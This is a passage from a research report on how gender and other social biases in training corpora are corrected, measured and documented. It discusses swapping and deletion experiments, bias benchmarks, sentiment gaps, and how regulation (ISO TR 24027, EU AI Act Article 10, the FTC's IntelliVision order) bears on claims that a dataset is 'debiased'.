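Much of this may be noise. They trained each model once, with a single random seed, and ran no significance tests. The scores for Christians move in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that the test has only about 80 sentences on Christians and that each step is one changed answer. Scores also shifted in both directions. The six TinyBERT models trained from scratch without stereotyped sentences have 30 scores for groups that the deletion didn't target. Of these, 11 moved away from 50, 18 moved towards it and one stayed the same.

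They also further trained a much larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text that didn't mention women. Its score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3, while its scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. But they compared it only with the original model, so further training on any Wikipedia text might have had the same effect. The rise for Christians also amounts to only about one changed answer.

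The experiment is a good reason to test groups that a correction doesn't target, but it is weak evidence that any particular side effect would happen again.

### Swapping before a model learns anything

Trhlik and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on about 100 million words, including children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia. Training takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. The shorter training time made it practical to train one model per correction and others on control texts.

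In the first experiment, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Both models learned the language more slowly. But the swapped copies clearly reduced measured bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar results for the swapped corpus.

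Random duplicates aren't quite the right control, because many of them contain no gendered words. Duplicating the gendered sentences without swapping them would have isolated the effect of the swap. Still, extra gendered text seems unlikely to reduce gender bias without the swap, so the result is fairly convincing.

A second experiment dealt with the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers labelled toxic or hateful:

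- Deleting them reduced measured bias substantially and made the model slightly worse at language.
- Deleting as many harmless sentences made the model worse by about the same amount but didn't reduce bias as much.
- Having Llama 3.3 rewrite them politely, while keeping the meaning, reduced bias surprisingly little.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have brought its own biases into the corpus. Another possibility is that the text kept hostile claims about groups, which a model can still learn after the insults are removed. If so, curators would need to do more than soften the tone, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

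### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the two studies is how much of the model's training used corrected text. Trhlik and colleagues trained a small model only on corrected text. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 18.7 million tokens, but it had already learned from about 15 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as many. They say that so little text may not override what a model learned before.

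Training from scratch doesn't guarantee an unbiased model either, as the Wikipedia experiment shows. The type of swap probably matters. Trhlik and colleagues balanced the two groups by keeping the original sentences and adding swapped copies. The Wikipedia experiment replaced every reference, which just exchanges the groups, so a model should learn the stereotypes in reverse. TinyBERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs did cross the neutral point of 50, falling from 51.2 to 44.3, when it learned from the swapped text. GPT-2's StereoSet scores for women and men fell but stayed above 50, perhaps because names and other clues still pointed to the original gender.

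The results also depend on the test. For the six TinyBERT models trained without stereotyped sentences, the overall StereoSet score hardly changed, moving from 54.7 to between 54.1 and 54.9. On CrowS-Pairs, the same models got worse, moving from 54.4 to between 57.7 and 59.7. The CrowS-Pairs baseline may not be a proper control, since the paper lists the same baseline for models trained on all of Wikipedia and on 5% of it. Trhlik and colleagues averaged the two tests into one score, which makes trends easier to see but hides disagreements like this.

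All of these models are far smaller than current frontier models, and most are old, so we don't yet know how corrected data would affect a frontier model.

### A stereotype test is not a test of tone

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. One StereoSet example tests whether a good schoolgirl "does" or "misses" her homework. Neither benchmark measures how the model writes about people. A model could have a perfect score on both and still write the two pharmacists' profiles, with Keller quoted on his work and Brandt described as cheerful and grateful.

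Huang and colleagues tested tone by having models continue openings such as "My friend is a baker, and we ...", changing only the occupation, country or name. They scored the sentiment of 1,000 continuations per opening from 0 to 1. With GPT-2, continuations about a baker were more positive than those about an accountant.

They compared the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. If half the texts about a group score 0.1 and half score 0.9, the average is 0.5, the same as for a group whose texts all score a neutral 0.5. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In this example it is 0.4, because every score in the first group is 0.4 away from 0.5. For the baker and the accountant it was 0.13.

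Huang and colleagues then reduced such differences by changing how the model learns rather than correcting the corpus. In one check with human ratings, the distance between the ratings for a designer and an accountant fell from 0.33 to 0.06. But their models also wrote less about the person. In the model trained on news, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 2.4% with the strongest version of one method. A model can easily equalize tone by changing the subject, so a tester should also check that the text is still about the person.

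None of the three experiments with corrected corpora included a test like this, so they don't show whether the corrected models wrote about different groups in a more equal tone or quoted and named people from those groups more equally.

### Asking the same question two ways

The result of a stereotype test can change with its wording. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) call this a framing effect in *DeFrame*. They use "framing" to mean how a question is put to a model, for example "Are men more rational than women?" or "Are women more emotional than men?" Elsewhere in this report, the word refers to how a text portrays a person.

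The study tested eight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. It used questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test, that the accompanying story doesn't answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". On average, bias was about twice as large for negative questions as for positive ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the disability bias score was 13.1 with negative questions and 0.9 with positive ones, where 0 means no bias, so a test with only positive questions would have found almost none.

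The pattern was reversed on requests that invite a stereotyped answer, where all eight models gave more harmful answers when the wording was positive. Lim and colleagues think models are worse at detecting a stereotype when it sounds favourable.

In a third test, on yes-or-no decisions about people, the wording could change which group a model favoured. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men when the wording was positive, and the reverse when it was negative.

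Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model answers a question, rephrases it the opposite way, writes a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its answer. On BBQ, this reduced the average bias score by 93% and the difference between wordings by 92%. The method changes the model's answers without changing what the model learned, and it takes four calls to the model per question.

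Testers comparing models trained on corrected and uncorrected data should ask every question in both wordings. Otherwise a correction may seem to work only because it changed the answers to the one wording they used.

A model can also do well on direct questions by declining to answer. On the BBQ questions above, a model that always picks "unknown" gets a perfect score, whatever associations it has. Lim and colleagues cite work by Bai and others in which models appeared unbiased when asked about stereotypes but showed bias when they assigned roles to people. They also cite a study by Gupta and others in which models did worse on various tasks when told to answer as members of certain groups.

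*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) used another indirect test, comparing what models wrote about "we" and about "they". Nearly all the models were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they". Evaluations of corrected models should also include indirect tasks, such as writing references for comparable women and men.

### Does a sentiment gap in a corpus pass into a model?

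It would be surprising if it didn't, since a language model learns which words tend to follow others. But direct evidence is thin.

The closest experiment is in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), where researchers fine-tuned language models on tweets by US partisans. Afterwards, the models' sentences about "them" were almost seven times as likely to be negative as their sentences about "us". In a further test, the researchers removed either positive sentences about the ingroup or negative sentences about the outgroup before fine-tuning. Removing half of these sentences reduced the bias only slightly, and removing all of them reduced it further.

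This is good evidence that the tone of training text affects the tone of a model's writing. It also suggests that a filter that catches half of the hostile sentences may not help much. However, partisan tweets are openly warm or hostile, and the groups were "us" and "them". Training on newspaper text that is slightly colder about women, or quotes them less, could have a much weaker effect.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared the sentiment of text generated by models trained on different corpora with the sentiment of Wikipedia articles. The models tended to amplify Wikipedia's patterns, or to write even more neutrally about groups that Wikipedia already treated neutrally. Models trained on a healthcare corpus showed no shift in sentiment by gender, while a model trained on the web corpus FineWeb was slightly more negative about men. But the paper compared every model with Wikipedia.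 To show that a gap passes from a corpus into a model, a study has to measure the gap in each model's own training text.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem in fairness research. Researchers know that training data is unbalanced and that models are biased, but they lack studies that quantitatively connect the two through every stage of training. For example, nobody knows what share of women an image generator's training data would need for the generator to show women in a profession at a chosen rate, and using the chosen rate itself doesn't work.

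In the occupation test, female words probably made up about 42% of the gendered words in the training text after careful swapping, but about 61% of those in the largest model's completions. The two figures needn't match, because the prompts were all about jobs and the training text wasn't. Still, a curator could not have predicted the share in the completions from the share in the training text.

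A more direct test would train models on text with known sentiment gaps between women and men. A researcher could take biographies of comparable women and men, produce versions of the corpus with gaps of 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and train several models on each version. Each model would then write thousands of profiles of women and men in the same jobs, and the researcher would score them all with the same tool. If the gap in the profiles grows with the gap in the corpus, the models are learning the difference in tone, and the slope shows how much of it they reproduce. The same design would work for direct quotations or first names, which are easier to measure than tone.

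## What may be claimed for a debiased dataset

Correcting a corpus and making a model fairer are different achievements, but people use the word "debiased" for both. A curator who calls a dataset debiased could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| We changed a named feature | "We swapped gendered words in 16% of the sentences that mention gender." | A comparison of the original and corrected texts, with a human check of a sample |
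| A named difference fell on a named measure | "The sentiment gap between women and men fell from 0.15 to 0.11." | Scores for both versions from the same tool, with a margin of error for the change |
| No difference above a stated margin remains | "The sentiment gap is now smaller than 0.05." | An equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand, and a check of the scorer's own bias |
| Models trained on the data treat the groups fairly | "Our model writes equally warm references for women and men." | Models trained on both versions, tests of the intended task, and a stated standard of fairness |

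Even a claim to have changed the data needs checking, because a program's log records its changes but not whether they were correct. When Görge and colleagues had a person check their careful method of swapping gendered words, only 77% of its decisions were correct.

### Why one claim doesn't establish the next

A curator can change a lot of text without affecting the sentiment gap. In the running example, dropping half of the mentions of men removes a third of all mentions in the corpus, but the expected sentiment gap stays at 0.15.

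A gap can also fall and still be too large. Deleting all the abuse from the same corpus lowers the gap to 0.126. That is an improvement, but if the largest acceptable gap is 0.05, the remaining gap is about two and a half times the limit.

A model can treat groups unfairly even if its training corpus has no large sentiment gap. The corpus may still quote women less than men, or the model may have learned from other text to write about women differently. Görge and colleagues cite several studies that found no correlation between bias in data and bias in models. They also cite one in which changes to the data, such as CDA, often hid a model's bias instead of removing it.

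The claims don't follow in the other direction either. A corpus with no large gap may have had none before it was edited. A measured gap can shrink because the curator switched to another sentiment tool. A model can behave well even if nobody corrected its training data for tone. In Rickman's study of case notes, Llama 3 summarised men's and women's notes alike, although it was trained mostly on ordinary text that probably contains differences in tone between the two.

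A claim about models also has to name the models and the task, because a curator can't test every model that someone might later train on the corpus.

### What to report

The natural place for this evidence is a data sheet, a document that accompanies a dataset and describes its origin, contents and processing. Görge and colleagues list data sheets and "data bias profiles" among the ways to manage bias in data. For a corrected corpus, the documentation should cover six things:

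1. the groups and attributes examined, how the curator assigned people to groups, and how many people remained "unknown"
2. each intervention, in order, with the share of the text it altered
3. the measures the curator used, and the obvious ones the curator didn't use
4. each gap before and after correction, with intervals
5. the material removed, and whose it was
6. tests on trained models, or a plain statement that there were none

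Naming the attribute matters because "debiased" alone suggests that the curator dealt with every kind of bias. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on more than a dozen grounds, including religion, disability and age. Görge and colleagues point out that many methods for detecting and reducing bias have been evaluated only on gender.

Anyone who reports the share of text altered should also state the total it was measured against. Görge and colleagues deleted 13,452 stereotyped sentences, which were 2.6% of the sentences that mention gender but a smaller share of the whole corpus. The report should also include a version number and preferably a list of the affected documents. Urchs and colleagues first reported removing 16% of their newspaper corpus and later about 1%, so a user who knows only that the corpus is "filtered" can't tell which figure applies.

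For each measure, the curator should report the two groups' averages as well as the gap between them, because the gap also closes when the text about men becomes colder. The curator should also note which measures were used to choose the edits, since improvement on those is partly guaranteed.

The change in a gap needs its own interval. The corrected corpus contains mostly the same documents as the original, so errors in the two gaps largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A curator who only checks whether the two gaps' intervals overlap can therefore miss a real change. It is better to resample whole documents, as for a single gap, and calculate the change in the gap each time.

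Text can belong to a group because it is about them or because they wrote it, and a filter can remove these two kinds of text at different rates. Deas and colleagues found that the block list used on the web corpus C4 removed documents classified as African American Language at a much higher rate than documents overall. A table of deletions by the gender of the people mentioned would not have shown this.

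### A poor and a good statement

Suppose a curator has 40,000 newspaper profiles, 15,000 of women and 25,000 of men, and edits them to reduce gender differences. The curator then publishes the result with this description:

> We debiased the corpus by removing toxic content and neutralising biased language. This reduced gender bias by 67%, making the corpus suitable for training fair models.

A good statement about the same corpus would be longer:

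> We edited 40,000 newspaper profiles to reduce differences in how they describe women and men. We did not examine other groups. We took each person's gender from the pronouns in the original text and left out profiles without any. We deleted 600 profiles that a classifier had flagged and a person had confirmed as abusive, 360 of women (2.4% of the women's profiles) and 240 of men (1.0%). A language model then rewrote passages in 6,000 of the remaining profiles, 4,200 of women and 1,800 of men, changing 1.5% of all words. We checked 400 of the rewritten profiles against the originals and found new factual errors in 12. The table shows the gaps before and after editing. We chose the margins before editing and used none of these measures to select edits. Among people in the same occupation, the average sentiment of women's profiles rose from −0.02 to +0.04, while the average for men's stayed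 at +0.07. The gap fell by 0.06 (90% interval 0.055 to 0.065). It is the same size whether we give the scorer only men's names or only women's names. We could not correct the gap in direct quotation, because we had no record of what people said beyond what the newspapers printed. We did not measure agency or which traits the profiles mention. We fine-tuned one language model on each version of the text, with three runs per version, and had it write new profiles. The sentiment gap in these was 0.07 with the original text and 0.06 with the edited text. The difference of 0.01 has a 90% interval of −0.02 to 0.04, so we do not claim that the edited text produces fairer models.

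| Difference between women and men | Before (90% interval) | After (90% interval) | Margin | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, all profiles | 0.14 (0.13 to 0.15) | 0.08 (0.07 to 0.09) | 0.05 | No |
| Sentiment, same occupation | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.10) | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) | 0.05 | Yes |
| Share of quotations that are direct, same occupation | 12 points (10.5 to 13.5) | 11 points (9.5 to 12.5) | 3 points | No |
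| Use of first names, same occupation | 18 points (16 to 20) | 1 point (0 to 2) | 3 points | Yes |

The 67% in the poor statement is the fall in sentiment from 0.09 to 0.03 among people in the same occupation. The same table also supports figures of 43% for sentiment across all profiles, 8% for quotation and 94% for first names. "Gender bias" has no single size that could fall by 67%, and a reader of the poor statement can't tell which figure the curator picked.

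The poor statement also omits the errors that rewriting introduced. If 12 profiles in a sample of 400 contain such errors, about 180 of all 6,000 probably do. A historian would want to know that before quoting a rewritten profile, and might prefer to quote the original.

The good statement is too long for a title or catalogue entry. A short version could be "Newspaper profiles corrected for gender differences in sentiment and naming within occupations; differences in quotation remain." This still includes the attribute, the measures and the main difference that the correction didn't fix.

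### Definitions of bias in ISO/IEC TR 24027

Görge and colleagues take their definition of bias from *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021). ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, but this document is a technical report, which describes good practice and doesn't set requirements.

It defines bias in general as "systematic differences in treatment" of objects, people or groups, which is broad enough to include tone and framing. A newspaper that regularly paraphrases women and quotes men treats them differently, whatever anyone later does with the text.

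The definition of data bias is narrower. Görge and colleagues quote a definition of it as properties of the data that, if nobody addresses them, lead to AI systems that "perform better or worse for different groups". Under this definition, a colder tone counts as data bias only if it affects how a system performs for different groups. A curator who measures only the text can show that a difference in treatment shrank, but needs evidence from trained models to show that data bias was reduced.

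The introduction to TR 24027 also distinguishes unwanted bias from bias that a system needs to work. It calls AI systems whose outcomes are free of unwanted bias "a challenging goal", but adds that such bias can be treated. A claim to have removed all bias from a corpus would therefore be hard to prove, and also odd, since a system may need some of it.

None of the document's clause headings mentions tone, sentiment or framing. The metrics it names, such as equality of opportunity and demographic parity, compare a system's decisions or predictions across groups. They work well for a tool that accepts or rejects job applicants but can't be applied directly to a collection of profiles. However, one heading names Simpson's paradox, which is relevant to anyone comparing average tone. In this paradox, a difference reverses once the data are split into subgroups, as happened with the politicians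 and athletes in the running example.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias covers only high-risk AI systems. These include many tools for choosing job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Someone who only publishes a corpus isn't a provider, but a provider who trains a high-risk system on that corpus has to know where the text came from and how the curator cleaned and labelled it.

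Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Article 10 doesn't mention tone, sentiment or framing, but it could still cover them if they are likely to have one of those effects. A recruitment tool trained on profiles like Brandt's might learn to associate women with being pleasant rather than capable, and discriminate against them as a result. Its provider would then have to examine how the training text describes women. The same profiles probably wouldn't matter in the training data for a program that writes crossword clues.

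As of December 2026, these obligations don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Providers will be able to rely on harmonised standards, which are official technical specifications. A system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only the quality management standard as published and the other standards for high-risk systems as still in development. So there is no official figure for how large a sentiment gap may be, and a curator has to choose and defend a margin.

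The Omnibus also affects documentation through the new Article 4a, which covers data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Auditors often have to label people by these characteristics to look for bias. The article allows providers and deployers of AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the labels on to anyone else, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

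A later auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the comparison with the same labels, and the published figures may be the only surviving evidence. Anyone working under this rule should measure the gaps in both versions, and estimate how many labels are wrong, before deleting anything.

### The IntelliVision case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the United States. In December 2024 it took action against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for the claim. It also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images, rather than on millions of faces as advertised.

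IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 5–0. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits the company from claiming that its facial recognition technology lacks bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. The company must document the dates, methods and results of its tests, where the images came from and how it modified them. It must also record any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results".

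The order binds only IntelliVision's work on facial recognition. It mentions "sentiment", but as something software infers from a person's face. Curators of text could still adopt its rule on contrary evidence. For the invented corpus, they would keep and report the failed test on quotation along with the successful one on first names.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the complaint against IntelliVision but did not accept that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group. Other definitions of bias might consider the developers' intent, how carefully they worked, or whether a difference reflects reality. Ferguson argued that IntelliVision could have stated which definition it meant. Because it didn't, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates.

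This is one commissioner's reasoning, not a ruling on datasets. But it relies on the FTC's general advertising policies from the 1980s, so there is no obvious reason it would apply only to faces. A company that sold a corpus as having "zero gender bias" might have to show that the text is equally warm about women and men, quotes them equally, and produces models that treat them fairly. A company that claimed only to have narrowed the sentiment gap between women and men in the same occupation would have much less to prove.

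Since the case, the FTC, which Ferguson now chairs, has proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (July 2026; discussed in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The statement's title suggests that the agency is also concerned about changes that make AI less accurate. Curators therefore have another reason to count the factual errors that their edits introduce.

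### Should curators stop saying "debiased"?

One argument against the word "debiased" is that it sounds final. People outside the field will probably assume a debiased dataset is free of bias, or at least safe to train on, the two claims curators can least often support. The term can mislead, as in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment with word vectors, where a classifier could still recover the original gender leaning of most strongly gendered words after "debiasing".

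A dataset's name also reaches more people than its documentation does. A developer may download a file called "news-debiased", train a model on it and describe the model as trained on debiased data. By then, everyone involved may have forgotten that the curator measured only sentiment, and only for women and men.

People who accept the word "debiased" can reply that it only means a bias is smaller than before on some stated measure. "Decaffeinated" is used in a similar way. Decaffeinated coffee still contains a little caffeine, and hardly anyone feels deceived.

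They can also argue that demanding proof of no remaining bias would do harm. Ruling out even a modest gap can take thousands of human labels, and the proof gets harder with each added claim. Suppose a curator tests three measures for each of 14 attributes, or 42 tests in all. Even a corpus with no gaps and a 95% chance of passing each test would have only about a 12% chance of passing them all, assuming the tests are independent. A curator who expects to fail might not bother to correct the corpus, and developers would then train on the original with all the abuse still in it. The AI Act doesn't require such proof either, since Article 10 calls for appropriate measures rather than a guarantee that no bias remains.

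This is a good argument against requiring proof that no bias remains, but a weak one for keeping the word "debiased". A curator who has made a partial correction can say exactly what improved, which takes no more evidence than using "debiased" honestly. The comparison with coffee also fails in one important way, because everyone agrees on how to measure caffeine, while a corpus can improve on sentiment and stay the same on quotation.

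"Debiasing" is a reasonable name for a method because it describes its purpose. For a dataset, "corrected for gender differences in sentiment" is a better description than "debiased", and it belongs in both the file name and the data sheet.
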